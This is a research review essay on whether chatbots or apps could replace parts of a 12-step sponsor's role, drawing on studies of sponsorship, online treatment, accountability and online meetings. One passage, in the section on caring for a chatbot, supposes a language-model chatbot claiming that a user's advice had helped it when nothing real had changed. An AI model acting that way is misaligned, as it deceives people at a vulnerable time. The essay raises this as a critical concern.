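Rynes and Tonigan found that having a sponsor predicted later abstinence, but growth in the newcomer's sober network did not explain why. They had expected it to, since the simplest explanation for a sponsor's effect is that a sponsor introduces the newcomer to other sober people. They measured sponsorship first, then the sober network, then abstinence. Five earlier studies had suggested the opposite, but such studies often measured friends and drinking at the same time, and the effect they found was small.

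One possible reason is that sponsors mostly help members directly. The Recovery Research Institute suggests they do this through frequent check-ins, encouragement, practical ways to cope and the example of someone who has recovered. Another possibility is that members meet sober people at meetings whether or not they have a sponsor. A crude count of sober friends could also have hidden the effect.

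A chatbot could offer little in place of a sponsor's introductions except directions to a meeting. If the value of a sponsor lies instead in what passes between the two people, a chatbot may be able to provide the advice and encouragement. But Kelly's questionnaire suggests that part of that value depends on feeling liked and understood by a particular person.

### Being a sponsor

Among drug injectors in Baltimore, sponsorship seemed to benefit only the sponsor. *Effects of Sponsorship in 12-Step Treatment of Injection Drug Users* (Crape, Latkin and colleagues, 2002) surveyed 503 current and former injectors every six months. At the start, it grouped them into people outside AA and NA, members without a sponsor, members with one, and members who sponsored others. Sponsors were much more likely than the others to stay abstinent for a year. Members who had a sponsor did no better than people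 without one.

The second finding conflicts with Tonigan and Rice's, perhaps because the participants were so different. Crape's team recruited people from the community and notes that many of them wanted to go on injecting. A sponsor may have little to offer someone who does not intend to stop.

The first finding is weaker evidence for the helper effect than it looks, because people who are already doing well are more likely to become sponsors. AA reinforces this by suggesting that newcomers choose a sponsor with at least a year of sobriety. Suppose, as an invented example, that sponsoring has no effect and a fellowship has 200 members. Half have been sober for over a year and have an 80% chance of staying sober for another. The other half are newcomers with a 30% chance. If 40 of the long-sober members are sponsors, 32 of them, or 80%, will be sober a year later. Among the other 160 members,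 48 long-sober members and 30 newcomers will be sober, or 49%. The sponsors' rate is 31 points higher even though sponsoring had no effect.

Crape and his co-authors controlled for meeting attendance, marriage, employment, treatment, HIV status and involvement in community organisations. Their list of controls omits how long each person had already been clean, which produces the gap in the example. The same problem affects a long-term follow-up described in *Alcoholism Treatment in the United States*, in which 91% of sponsors reported complete or stable recovery. McGovern, Addison and McGovern (2021), in *An Exploration of the Psycho-Social Benefits of Providing Sponsorship and Supporting Others*, cite research in which 90% of people who reached five to seven years of abstinence had sponsored someone. They acknowledge that sponsoring may have kept these people abstinent, or that they may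 have become sponsors because they had been abstinent for a long time.

Evidence from people at the start of recovery is more useful, because none of them has had time to build long-term sobriety. Zemore and Kaskutas (2008), in *12 Step Involvement and Peer Helping in Day Hospital and Residential Programs*, studied 503 day-hospital and 230 residential patients. Those who gave fellow patients more help during treatment were more likely to be sober later, partly because they became more involved in 12-step groups. Pagano and colleagues found a similar link in Project MATCH. Patients who were helping other alcoholics by the end of treatment were less likely to relapse over the next year, regardless of how many meetings they attended. Neither study rules out selection, because patients who were recovering well may have had more energy for helping.

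A programme that gets people to help others would provide a stronger test, and MAAEZ (Making Alcoholics Anonymous Easier) came close to providing one. It is a group course that prepares patients in treatment centres for 12-step culture. *Do particular AA activities explain the effect of a 12-step facilitation program* (Subbaraman, Kaskutas and Zemore, 2010) compared 312 patients offered MAAEZ with 196 given usual care. The MAAEZ patients had higher odds of abstinence at 12 months, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (odds ratio 1.58, p = 0.063).

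Doing service was the only activity that seemed to mediate the effect in the whole sample. Having a sponsor did so only among patients who had already attended more than 90 meetings, for whom it explained about a quarter of the effect. Some summaries, including Chestnut Health Systems', give the 25% figure as if it applied to everyone.

*Involvement in 12-Step Activities and Treatment Outcomes* (2013), by Zemore, Subbaraman and Tonigan, seems to reach a different conclusion from the same 508 patients. Of the eight activities compared, only attending meetings and having a sponsor predicted abstinence strongly and consistently. Service, a home group, friendships with members and reading predicted it only in some analyses. The two results are compatible, because a programme can only work through something it changes. If MAAEZ led more patients to do service but few additional patients to get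 a sponsor, sponsorship could matter a great deal and still not explain the programme's effect.

McGovern and colleagues interviewed 36 people in the north of England who had sponsored others in AA or NA, and their accounts give some idea of what helpers gain. Some had learned ways to avoid relapse from the people they sponsored. Others found that retelling their own story helped them understand it, and many said they had become better at getting on with people. A few spoke at length about first being asked to sponsor someone, which Anne, two years into AA, described as "like a badge of honour." Sponsors also described the risk of burnout, especially those with several sponsees or with children to look after, and AA warns that taking on too much can put a sponsor's own sobriety at risk. Everyone in the study had been drug-free for at least six months, so it missed sponsors who had recently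 relapsed, who might have described the work less favourably.

Helping others probably helps the helper, since the effect shows up among patients who are new to recovery as well as among established sponsors. Nobody has measured the size of the effect in a way that rules out selection bias.

### Which parts of the job could software do?

Researchers have mostly recorded whether a person has a sponsor, so there is less evidence on the separate things sponsors do. Timko and colleagues (2005) list four parts of 12-step membership that predict better outcomes: attending meetings, getting involved through service or sponsorship, working the Steps, and believing in the programme's principles. Only some of these depend on a sponsor. The table covers six of a sponsor's functions.

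| What the sponsor does | Evidence that it matters | Could an AI do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Is reachable | Indirect. The bond predicts abstinence beyond contact alone | Yes, at any hour |
| Teaches the Steps | Moderate. Working the Steps predicts better outcomes, according to Timko and colleagues | Mostly, except for hearing a confession |
| Has lived through addiction | Members value it, but no study here isolates its effect | No |
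| Notices danger signs | AA members' experience, with no direct test | Partly, from what the user types or logs |
| Introduces new people | Mixed. Rynes and Tonigan found that network growth did not explain the sponsor's effect | Partly. It can find a meeting but cannot go along |
| Needs the sponsee in return | Helpers do better, though selection explains some of this | No, though it can imitate need |

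Software's clearest advantage is that it is easy to reach, but a sponsor's absence has some use in Alcoholics Anonymous (AA). A newcomer whose sponsor doesn't answer is supposed to turn to other members, and a chatbot that always answers removes that reason to contact them. AA also warns that a newcomer's complete dependence on a sponsor, beyond the first days, often harms them both. A sponsor worn out by constant calls has a reason to raise the problem, while a chatbot would raise it only if its developers had designed it to.

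A language model can explain the Steps well enough, since AA has published a large literature on them. But sponsors mostly teach by describing how they worked through the Steps themselves. A sponsor's account of making amends to a former employer is both a lesson in Step Nine and evidence that a person can get through it. A chatbot could only pass on somebody else's account.

AA members tend to be too certain that personal experience of addiction makes for better help. Crape's team reports a view, found in 12-step literature and among some treatment specialists, that sponsors understand addicts' problems better than professional therapists do. But sponsees in a survey summarised by Chestnut Health Systems rated trustworthiness, discretion and integrity as the most important qualities in a sponsor, and none of these requires a history of drinking. The survey can't settle the question because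 every sponsor has that history, so respondents had no sponsors without it for comparison.

Anat Perry, who studies empathy, told Nautilus that chatbots can express an understanding of someone's point of view and a wish to relieve their pain, but cannot share the feeling itself, because that comes from real-life experience. When a chatbot claims to share a user's experience, she says, "it's just faking it." A user in early recovery might still find the words helpful, but could not reasonably take them as proof that recovery is possible, which is one of the main things a sponsor offers.

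Software might sometimes detect danger signs better than a person. A program could keep a record of cravings, late-night messages and the skipped meals at the start of the last relapse. But it would have only what the user typed or the phone collected, and a person close to drinking may stop opening the app. A sponsor can notice that someone missed a meeting and go to their house. Many sponsors think it important to call first after a relapse, because the newcomer may be too discouraged to call. Some sponsees dislike the attention. Alcoholics Anonymous describes one who resents having been "watched", while another complains that the sponsor should have spoken up sooner, and people might well react to software in both ways.

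### Looking after a chatbot

Users can't help an AI that has no needs, but developers could try to solve this by writing a chatbot with troubles of its own. Lee, Ackermans and colleagues (2019) built one at Eindhoven University of Technology for *Caring for Vincent*, which tested whether caring for a chatbot would make people more compassionate towards themselves. Self-compassion includes being kind to oneself after a failure and seeing one's troubles as part of ordinary human life. The study was not about addiction.

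Sixty-seven people with an average age of 25, most of them students, chatted with the chatbot Vincent on Facebook Messenger every day for two weeks. The researchers ranked them by their initial self-compassion scores and assigned them alternately to two versions of the program. One version gave care by leading users through exercises, such as writing themselves a supportive message. The other asked for care by telling users it was ashamed of arriving late at an IP address, had failed a programming course, and couldn't pay its server bill because it kept getting rejected for jobs. Both versions were rule-based, and participants' replies could not change the story.

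Self-compassion started at about 3.14 on a five-point scale in both groups. It rose to 3.26 among people who looked after Vincent, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.029), and to 3.18 among people whom Vincent looked after, which was not significant. Lee and her co-authors concluded that the version of Vincent that needed care worked better.

The data do not show that the needy Vincent worked better than the other version. A direct test of the difference between them gave p = 0.449, meaning that if the two versions worked equally well, chance would produce a gap at least this large almost half the time. The significant result for the needy Vincent also relies on a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.06. Women and people with low initial scores improved more with the needy version, but these comparisons were exploratory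 and involved fewer than 20 people each. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so some of the rise could have come from answering the same questionnaire twice.

A newer trial suggests that a chatbot can raise self-compassion without asking the user for help. In *Caring with AI* (Chen, Hartanto and Cheng, 2026), a randomised trial with 220 participants, students had three short sessions with a customised version of ChatGPT. Compared with an active control, the sessions increased self-compassion and reduced depression, anxiety and stress. The trial did not include a chatbot that asked for help, so it can't show which approach is better. None of this work measured drinking or drug use.

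Vincent's users did behave like helpers. They gave it practical advice 41 times, such as how to plan its time, and some told it that everyone makes mistakes. One asked at the end, "can I keep him?" Another was angry because Vincent had joked about wiping part of its server and then didn't reply to a worried message. So people can feel concern for a made-up character even when they know they are talking to a program.

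But sponsors find out whether a real person got through the night, and Vincent's users could not. Vincent thanked them for their help, but its troubles followed the same script whatever they advised. Paddy, a sponsor whom McGovern and colleagues interviewed, had spent years in prison or homeless, and said that being asked to sponsor someone brought "that responsibility which I've avoided all my life." A language-model chatbot could act on a user's advice and report that it had worked, which would make the exchange far more convincing, but the advice would not have made anyone more sober. If users understood that, the benefit would have to come from the act of helping alone, and if they did not, the chatbot would be deceiving people at a vulnerable time.

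In Cursor's *Vincent, the chatbot in need of help*, Lee suggested that digital technology might be an alternative for people who have nobody close by to care for. That is reasonable for someone who is housebound or lives far from any group. But most people who go to AA or NA already have someone to help, because new members keep arriving and need a lift, a phone number or a cup of coffee. For a member who is too anxious to approach newcomers, practising with a chatbot that plays one could be useful.

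## Can people be held accountable by software?

A newcomer who has told a sponsor to expect them at Tuesday's meeting has an extra reason to go. Psychologists call this accountability, meaning a person's expectation that they may have to justify what they did or failed to do. In a relationship like sponsorship, it has four parts: the sponsor expects a report, the newcomer cares what the sponsor thinks, the sponsor notices when no report comes, and the newcomer is expected to explain any lapse.

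A program can ask for a daily report, detect a missed one and prompt the user to explain a drink. It is less clear that users care how a program evaluates their answers. Researchers have tested many online treatment programmes both with and without a person checking on the user, and their findings help with this question.

### The supportive accountability model

Many people who sign up for an online treatment programme soon stop using it, but fewer stop if someone phones or emails them. *Supportive Accountability* (Mohr, Cuijpers and Lehman, 2011) proposes that people keep using a programme because they feel answerable to a coach they consider trustworthy, well-meaning and competent. In this model, the coach can be a volunteer or a doctor and can work entirely by email, but has to be human. Automatic reminders also help, according to the paper, but less than a person does.

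Coach and user should agree beforehand on what the user will report, because people who learn only afterwards that they must explain themselves tend to put their effort into excuses. The coach should ask about process, such as whether the user did this week's exercise, rather than outcomes, such as how depressed they feel. Organisational psychologists have mostly found that answering for outcomes makes people more distressed and less likely to do what they agreed to do. Close monitoring can also backfire if it feels controlling. Some highly motivated users may not need a coach, and others may do worse if the coach keeps checking after they have settled into the programme.

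A sponsor who asks about meetings, phone calls and Step work is asking about process. AA also celebrates an outcome, the length of time a member has been sober. If the model is right, counting sober time is riskier than asking about process, since a member who drinks after eleven months loses the count and may stay away out of embarrassment.

The model covers only whether people keep using a programme, and somebody can log in every day and still drink. It was also untested when Mohr and his co-authors published it, because they had assembled it from research on workplaces, motivation and communication by computer. Later studies have tested it only in part. *Application of the Supportive Accountability Model in Digital Health Interventions* (Kwok, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 36 studies of programmes with human support and found that researchers had paid little attention to users'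 bond with the coach or respect for them. Most of this work therefore tests whether checking on users helps, but not how much it matters who does it.

*Does Brief Telephone Support Improve Engagement With a Web-Based Weight Management Intervention?* reports a trial that added phone coaching based on the model to a weight-loss website and measured how accountable participants felt. Coached participants did not feel significantly more accountable than those who had only the website, but so many people dropped out that the trial could have missed a real difference. People without a coach already felt moderately accountable. The researchers thought this might be because of the site's weekly self-monitoring, tailored feedback and friendly tone, or just because participants knew they were in a study.

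### Online programmes with and without a person

*Effectiveness and treatment moderators of internet interventions for adult problem drinking* (Riper, Hoogendoorn and colleagues, 2018) combined individual data from 19 randomised trials of online alcohol programmes. The 14,198 participants drank an average of 38 units a week, with a unit being 10 grams of alcohol, or roughly half a pint of beer. In "guided" programmes, a professional or trained volunteer supported the user, usually by email. The table shows how many fewer units a week programme users drank than the comparison group.

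| Comparison group | Guided programme | Unguided programme | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | 15.0 | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| Leaflet, other minimal help or assessment only | 4.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| All trials | 10.0 | 3.2 | 6.8 |

Guided programmes look three times as effective in the bottom row partly because they were compared with waiting lists more often. Half of the guided comparisons used a waiting list, against three of the 19 unguided ones. Waiting lists make any programme look better, perhaps because people put off cutting down until their turn comes. If the guided trials had used them as rarely, the overall gap would be about 3 units a week by a rough calculation, less than half the headline figure. The evidence for guided programmes against anything other than a waiting list comes from only 389 people, and 43% of all participants gave no follow-up data.

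Trials that randomly assign people to the same kind of programme with or without guidance avoid this problem. *Self‐Guided Psychological Interventions for the Treatment and Prevention of Eating Disorders* pooled ten of them and found a small advantage for guidance (g = −0.26, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.13). The average guided patient did better than about 60% of unguided patients. People dropped out at similar rates with and without a guide, which fits poorly with the supportive accountability model, in which the coach keeps people in the programme.

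For people with an alcohol use disorder, the advantage may not last. *High- versus low-intensity internet interventions for alcohol use disorders (AUD)* followed patients for two years and found that the low-intensity programme, which had no therapist, did at least as well as the one with a therapist. Drinking in the therapist group went back up after treatment ended, while the other group was drinking less at 12 months than when treatment ended. The researchers suggest that the therapist may have provided a temporary boost. They also suggest that patients may have understated their drinking at the end of treatment to please the therapist, in which case accountability changed what patients reported more than how much they drank.

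Patients tend to want help from a person. In *Internet-delivered therapy for alcohol misuse*, most patients given a choice picked a therapist, although those who worked without one used the programme as much and were just as satisfied. Drinking fell in both groups. The patients who chose a therapist had more severe drinking problems and more anxiety, so the therapist may have helped more than the similar results suggest.

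The kind of contact probably matters more than whether a human is available. *Evaluation of the effectiveness of a 7-week minimal guided and unguided cognitive behavioral therapy-based stress-management APP for students* compared an app that included a human "e-coach" with a version that sent standard feedback and reminders. The coach made no significant difference. Only 60.5% of students with a coach used the chat, mostly for technical or organisational questions. *Internet-delivered unguided psychodynamic vs. cognitive behavior therapy for anxiety and depression symptoms* found no gain from adding a patient discussion forum to an unguided programme. Neither programme required users to report to a particular person who would contact them if they went quiet.

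Regular phone calls come closer to holding people accountable. *How effective are remote and/or digital interventions* (Kwan, Burchett and colleagues, 2025) pooled trials of remote support, which included phone calls from counsellors as well as software, for people in addiction treatment. Adding remote support to in-person care cut the odds of relapse by 39%, though the reviewers judged more than 70% of the outcomes to be at high risk of bias. One of the trials randomly assigned 240 patients in Switzerland to four groups. According to *Digital interventions for supporting alcohol abstinence in aftercare*, 57% were abstinent at six months with frequent calls, 48% with occasional calls, 46% with text messages and 36% with usual care alone. Abstinence rose with the amount of human contact, but with about 60 people in each group, only the difference between frequent calls and usual care was statistically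 significant.

### An AI programme against human coaches

The best test of replacing a human coach with software comes from diabetes prevention. *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues, 2025) recruited 368 overweight adults in Baltimore, Maryland, and Reading, Pennsylvania. All had prediabetes, which is blood sugar above the normal range but below the diabetic one. The researchers randomly referred half of them to Sweetch, an app that came with a Bluetooth scale, and the other half to a standard course with a human coach. The course met remotely every week for 16 sessions, then every two to four weeks for the rest of the year.

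Sweetch learned from each user's behaviour which prompts to send and when. Mathioudakis (2026) points out in *AI for Diabetes Prevention* that Sweetch did not use a language model or hold conversations, so the trial provides little evidence about chatbots.

Participants succeeded if they stayed below the diabetic range for the whole year and met at least one of three targets: losing 5% of body weight, losing 4% while exercising for at least 150 minutes a week, or lowering a measure of average blood sugar by 0.2 percentage points. In the app group 31.7% succeeded, compared with 31.9% in the coached group. The researchers had decided beforehand to call the app "noninferior", or not meaningfully worse, if they could rule out a shortfall of 15 percentage points or more. They ruled out any shortfall larger than 8.2 points.

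A 15-point margin would be far too wide for abstinence. In the two trials behind Cochrane's main result, twelve-step facilitation beat other counselling by only about 7 points, so an app could lose that whole advantage and still pass a test with that margin.

*AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* reports that more people started the app than the human-coached course (93% against 83%), and more finished it (64% against 50%). If everyone who succeeded had started their programme, the success rate among starters would be 34% for the app and 39% for the coaches. This suggests that the app did about as well as the coaches overall partly because it was easier to begin. It doesn't show that the coaches were better, because people who start a course may be unusually motivated.

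EMJ's *AI-led Diabetes Prevention Programme Proves Unsatisfying for Patients* reports that participants rated human coaching higher than the AI-led app on every aspect of acceptability. At the end of the year, 46.5% of the app group would have preferred a human coach, while 31.5% of the coached group would have preferred the app.

In *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*, Lalani, Siew and colleagues (2026) asked app users which features had helped. Half named the scale, but only 29% named the personalised notifications, which were the AI's main contribution. Leaderboards and competitions also did poorly. The typical participant opened the app on 98 of about 330 days, and use declined over the year. The app may have worked mainly by showing people their own weight, which doesn't depend on anyone else's opinion. But participants in both groups also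 knew that a research coordinator would weigh them at six and twelve months, and they wore an activity monitor for a week each month, so the trial compared two programmes that both included some human checking.

The result shows that an automated programme can match a human-led course for one kind of long-term behaviour change, but recovery from addiction differs in ways that could favour human support. Someone who overeats for a week can usually make up for it the next week, while someone who drinks may be in no state to open an app. People also have stronger reasons to hide a drink than a skipped walk, and a scale won't detect it. The coaches were also running a course, which is a different job from a sponsor's.

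### Paying people for clean tests

For drinking and drug use, the equivalent of the scale is a breath or saliva test. Contingency management is a treatment that rewards patients each time a test shows they have not used. An app can run it without a clinic visit. The app prompts the user for a test at an unpredictable time, the user blows into a pocket breathalyser while the phone's camera records who is doing it, and the app adds money to a payment card if the test is clean. The reward usually grows with each clean test and resets after a positive or missed one.

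Suppose the first clean test earns $2 and each one after it earns $1 more. Someone who has passed nine in a row would get $11 for the tenth. If they drink and fail it, they get nothing, and the next clean test pays only $2. Over the tenth test and the nine after it, they can now earn at most $54, which is $101 less than the $155 they would have earned by staying sober.

Under this scheme, a patient who misses a test loses a reward, and a false report is much harder to make than in a chat with a sponsor or a chatbot. But the patient does not have to explain anything or care what anyone thinks. Kwan and colleagues cite an earlier review of six studies that found a moderate reduction in drug use (g = 0.39) from digital programmes of this kind. Those programmes combined rewards with community reinforcement, which helps people build a more enjoyable life without drugs, so the rewards may not explain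 the whole effect. Alcohol is also harder to monitor than many drugs because it leaves the breath within hours, so someone tested once a day could drink between tests without being detected.

Mohr and colleagues advise against paying people to stay in a programme, because payment can weaken their interest in things they would have done anyway. They accept that it may help with dull or unpleasant tasks, and taking a breath test is probably one of those. Patients in Litt's prize draw did well while the prizes lasted and then slipped back, which suggests that the danger is real. An app that pays for clean tests also holds people accountable for an outcome, which Mohr and colleagues warn against. Perhaps this does harm mainly when people have to justify their outcomes to somebody, which a payment scheme doesn't require.

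### Admitting a lapse

The main argument for reporting to a machine is that it doesn't judge. Riper and colleagues report that problem drinkers count less stigma and greater comfort in disclosing among the major advantages of internet programmes. *User Perspectives on Conversational Agents for Preventive Alcohol Self-Help* gives stigma as one reason only about one in six people with an alcohol use disorder worldwide gets any treatment. Some of the others might admit how much they drink for the first time by typing it into a phone.

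In laboratory research reviewed by Mohr and colleagues, people disclosed more about themselves and asked each other more personal questions in text than face to face. The participants were writing to other people, so this supports the case for machines only indirectly. Removing the human reader might make honesty easier still. It would also remove the wish to please a therapist, which may have led patients in the two-year alcohol study to understate their drinking.

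The discomfort of telling a sponsor about a drink may also be useful. Dreading that conversation is a reason not to drink, though after a drink it becomes a reason to lie or stay away. An app that makes the confession painless gives people less reason to hide a drink, but it also removes whatever deterrent the dread provided. There is little direct evidence for this deterrent. Young adults with a stronger bond to their sponsor were somewhat more likely to be abstinent later, which is consistent with not wanting to disappoint the sponsor, but the bond could have helped in other ways.

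Accountability probably depends a lot on how people expect the listener to react. Someone who would hate to let their sponsor down, but trusts the sponsor to forgive them, has reason to stay sober and to admit a relapse, while someone who expects contempt has reason to stop making contact. Sponsors have an advantage over most clinicians because their sponsees know they have had drinking problems themselves. Accountability can also be mutual. Kwok and colleagues describe peers as holding each other responsible for their goals, and a sponsor who started drinking again would have to explain it to their sponsee.

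### A missed meeting and a drink

Maria, a hypothetical newcomer, is four months sober. On Tuesday she skips her usual meeting because of a bad day at work, and on Thursday she drinks three glasses of wine.

Maria's sponsor, Jo, expects her on Tuesday and notices that she isn't there. Jo texts at nine, and Maria replies that she had to work late. On Thursday, Maria walks past the wine in the supermarket and thinks about their call on Friday. That may be enough to stop her from buying any, but this time it isn't, and on Friday she doesn't answer the phone. Jo rings again on Saturday morning. Maria cries, tells Jo she drank, and has to explain what happened between Tuesday and Thursday, including the lie about work. Jo describes a relapse of her own and picks Maria up for a meeting that evening. All of this depends on Jo, who might have been on holiday on Tuesday, or believed the text and thought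 no more about it. Maria might also have dreaded the call so much that she avoided Jo for a month.

With a recovery app, Maria gets a reminder on Tuesday afternoon and another message that evening, because her phone's location shows that she did not go. She swipes both away. In the supermarket she may think of her count of sober days, but nobody will ask her about it. At eleven on Thursday night she truthfully logs three glasses of wine, within an hour of finishing them. The app asks what led up to it, and she types a paragraph about her manager. It suggests a plan for Friday evening and resets the count. By Friday the app has a more accurate record of the week than Jo had. If it also required breath tests, Maria would lose money for Thursday whether or not she logged the wine. But if she turns off notifications that weekend, nobody will know that anything has happened.

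Maria could have both. Describing the evening to the app might make it easier to tell Jo on Saturday, or it might relieve her enough that she doesn't bother. Researchers could find out which is more common by running a trial that asks people who log a lapse whether they also told a person, and how soon.

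## What changes when human peers meet online?

Replacing a sponsor like Jo with an app removes the human helper and moves the contact onto a screen. Online meetings make only the second change. Members who join by video still talk to people who used to drink, so if they do worse than similar members who meet in person, the cause must be the medium. A chatbot also works through a screen, so it would probably have the same disadvantages, plus any that come from not being human.

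### Meeting on a screen or in a room

Sarah Zemore and her colleagues at the Alcohol Research Group compared online and in-person mutual-help groups in 2025. According to the Recovery Research Institute's *Online vs in-person mutual-help groups*, they combined two groups of American adults recruited in 2015 and 2021. All 1,152 participants had met the criteria for an alcohol use disorder at some point in their lives and had been to at least one mutual aid meeting in the past month. Some went to 12-step groups, others to SMART Recovery, LifeRing or Women for Sobriety. Participants filled in a survey at the start and again after six and 12 months, and about 84% answered each follow-up.

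The researchers grouped people by whether they had attended meetings in person, online or both over the past 30 days, then looked at their drinking in the next survey. Online-only attenders had about half the odds of being abstinent that in-person attenders had. If 60% of in-person attenders were abstinent, for example, half the odds would mean about 43% of online-only attenders were. The online-only group was also more than twice as likely to report problems from drinking, and more than twice as likely to report a day of heavy drinking in the past month (at least four drinks for a woman or five for a man). Both gaps appeared at six months and at 12.

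People who went to both online and in-person meetings were as likely to be abstinent at six months as those who went only in person, but they had more heavy drinking and more problems. By 12 months the two groups were doing about equally well on every measure.

Online attenders were still more likely to be abstinent than people who attended no meetings, and less likely to drink heavily, though they had about as many problems from drinking. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of online meetings. Everyone was attending a group when the study began, so those who attended no meetings had stopped going, and some may have stopped because they had started drinking again.

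Zemore's team measured involvement by asking whether people went to meetings at least weekly, had a home group, had close friends or a sponsor to call on, had done service at a meeting in the past month, and had led a meeting. Online-only attenders scored lower, which statistically accounted for part of the difference in drinking. People who met all five conditions had 3.81 times the odds of abstinence of people who met none. If those who met none had a 30% chance of abstinence, for example, those who met all five would have a 62% chance. Greater involvement was associated with better results regardless of how people attended.

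The 3.81 figure probably overstates the effect of involvement. Groups are more likely to ask a sober member to lead a meeting than one who is still drinking, so sobriety can lead to involvement as well as result from it. The researchers controlled for earlier drinking, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The involvement score also gives all five answers equal weight, so it can't show whether having a friend to call matters more than making the coffee. Public Health Institute's *In Person or Online*, the press release for the study, describes the online group's worse results as "due to" lower involvement, a stronger claim than an observational study can support.

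One plausible reason people get less involved online is that much of the contact at an in-person meeting happens before and after it, when people exchange phone numbers and a newcomer can talk to a possible sponsor. On a video call, everyone shares one conversation and is alone again when the meeting ends. Zemore recommends going to at least some meetings in person. In an interview that the Alcohol Research Group republished, she said that attending meetings is only a first step, and that people aged 18 to 29 were less involved whichever group they attended.

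### Who chooses online meetings?

Participants chose how to attend, so the online group may have started with worse prospects. People who attended only online had more severe histories of alcohol use disorder, and fewer of them were abstinent when the study began. They were also less likely to have had specialist treatment or to want lifelong abstinence. The researchers adjusted for earlier drinking and many background characteristics, but not for participants' abstinence goals.

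That omission matters most for the abstinence result. Someone who cuts down to two glasses of wine on a Saturday, as they intended, counts as a failure on that measure. Goals explain less of the difference in heavy drinking and drinking problems, because a successful moderate drinker would have neither. But people who keep drinking have more opportunities for both than people who stop, so goals could account for some of that gap too.

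Separate analyses of the two groups of participants complicate these findings. Recovery Research Institute's *In-person versus online meetings* covers 531 people from the 2021 group. More than two-thirds of those who attended only online did not want to give up alcohol entirely, but in this group they had the *least* severe histories. Drinking did not differ significantly between formats, but only about 67 people attended only in person, so the researchers could easily have missed a real difference. They also measured attendance and drinking over overlapping periods.

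Online-only attenders in this group were less involved than in-person attenders, even though they were more likely to have been to eight or more meetings in the past month. So a shortage of meetings can't explain the difference. The questions in this analysis also covered socialising before and after meetings, seeing other members elsewhere and exchanging private messages.

In the 2015 group, by contrast, people who attended online had drunk more recently, had more severe problems and felt less confident that they could resist heavy drinking, according to Recovery Research Institute's *Online mutual-help meetings*. Recruitment may explain part of this, since the researchers found their 12-step members through In the Rooms, a website that hosts online meetings. Before the pandemic, online meetings may also have appealed mainly to people who were struggling, whereas by late 2021, 87% of participants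 were attending at least some meetings online. All three analyses draw on the same two groups of people, so they are not independent tests.

When lockdown closed Gamblers Anonymous meetings in the United Kingdom in March 2020, the fellowship moved them to Zoom within a couple of weeks. That summer, Penfold and Ogden interviewed 21 members who had attended both kinds of meeting, and reported the results in *Exploring the experience of Gamblers Anonymous meetings during COVID-19* (2021).

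Members liked the wider choice. One, Sebastian, was joining up to four meetings a week in places as far apart as Hawaii and Sydney. Another, Brian, had relapsed before and credited his progress to an online meeting that worked through the Steps, a kind that few British groups hold. But members found that online meetings could not fully replace in-person ones, and Penfold and Ogden describe a shift towards people thinking about their own needs more than the group's. Perhaps the wider choice contributed to this, because a member who can join meetings anywhere in the world has less reason to become a regular at one. The interviews took place during a lockdown and included only people still active in the fellowship, so they leave out anyone who dropped out when in-person meetings stopped.

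Selection probably explains some of the gap that Zemore's team found. But online attenders were less involved in all of these analyses, including that of the 2021 group, where they had the mildest histories, so meeting online does seem to reduce involvement.

### Remote care for people in treatment

Trials of remote treatment look much more encouraging. Kwan and colleagues reviewed 34 randomised trials with 6,461 people and found that adding remote help to in-person care cut the odds of relapse by 39% (odds ratio 0.61). The cut was larger when remote help replaced some or all in-person care (odds ratio 0.51, 95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.76), but replacing in-person care made no clear difference to the number of days people drank or used drugs. Most of the results had a high risk of bias, often because participants dropped out or because of how the trials measured drinking and drug use.

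The reviewers were surprised by the odds ratio of 0.51. They had assumed that a replacement would be a success if it did no worse than in-person care, and they could not explain why it did better. One reason may be that several of the seven programmes behind the figure added to in-person care instead of replacing it. In the trial with the most weight, an online programme was meant to replace about two hours of a clinician's time, but its patients went to about as many counselling sessions as the comparison group and so got more help overall. Three more of the seven programmes come from a trial in Philadelphia in which every patient also had the clinic's usual programme. When the reviewers removed the first trial, the effect grew slightly larger (odds ratio 0.45), but the three Philadelphia programmes were still included.

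These results are compatible with Zemore's because the two teams compared different things. Zemore's participants met other people in recovery, either online or in person. The trials in Kwan's review mostly tested help from professionals or structured programmes for patients already in treatment, and compared it with ordinary clinic care. Patients who get extra help may well do better than those who don't, even if peer groups work less well over video.

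Much of the "remote" help also came from a person on the telephone. Eleven of the 42 programmes in the review were delivered by phone, and in three of the seven supposed replacements a counsellor rang the patient. A counsellor who rings every week knows who the patient is and notices when nobody answers, whereas someone who joins a video meeting with the camera off can leave halfway through unnoticed.

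### Telephone counsellors and an app

In the Philadelphia trial, McKay, Gustafson and colleagues directly compared a human caller with an app (*Efficacy and comparative effectiveness of telephone and smartphone remote continuing care interventions*). They studied 262 people with a moderate or severe alcohol use disorder who had completed three weeks of an intensive outpatient programme. All of them could continue the programme, which offered nine hours a week of group counselling based on 12-step principles. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive nothing more, a year of telephone counselling, a year with a smartphone app called A-CHESS, or both.

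Patients in the telephone group met their counsellor once in person and could then have 16 calls of 15 to 30 minutes over the year, weekly at first and every other month by the end. The counsellor asked about drinking and risks, and they rehearsed how the patient would handle an upcoming difficult situation.

A-CHESS included a daily question about how confident users were of staying abstinent and weekly questions on ten factors that raise or lower the risk of relapse. It also offered relaxation exercises, games for distraction, online contact with peers, details of nearby mutual aid meetings and a panic button that alerted the user's supporters. The table shows the percentage of days on which people drank heavily, which was about 38% before the study.

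| Group | Months 1–12 | Month 18, six months after support ended |
|---|---|---|
| Usual programme only | 10.3% | 8.1% |
| Plus telephone counselling | 5.4% | 10.0% |
| Plus A-CHESS | 6.8% | 8.8% |
| Plus both | 6.0% | 5.5% |

During the year, the app, the counsellors and the two combined all reduced heavy drinking, with negligible differences between them. The counsellors' patients were also less likely than the usual-care group to drink at all, while the app's advantage on that measure was not statistically significant. The app's effect on heavy drinking also fell just short of significance when the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups at the start. At 18 months, none of the groups differed significantly. Two of the researchers hold shares in a company that distributes technology for addiction care.

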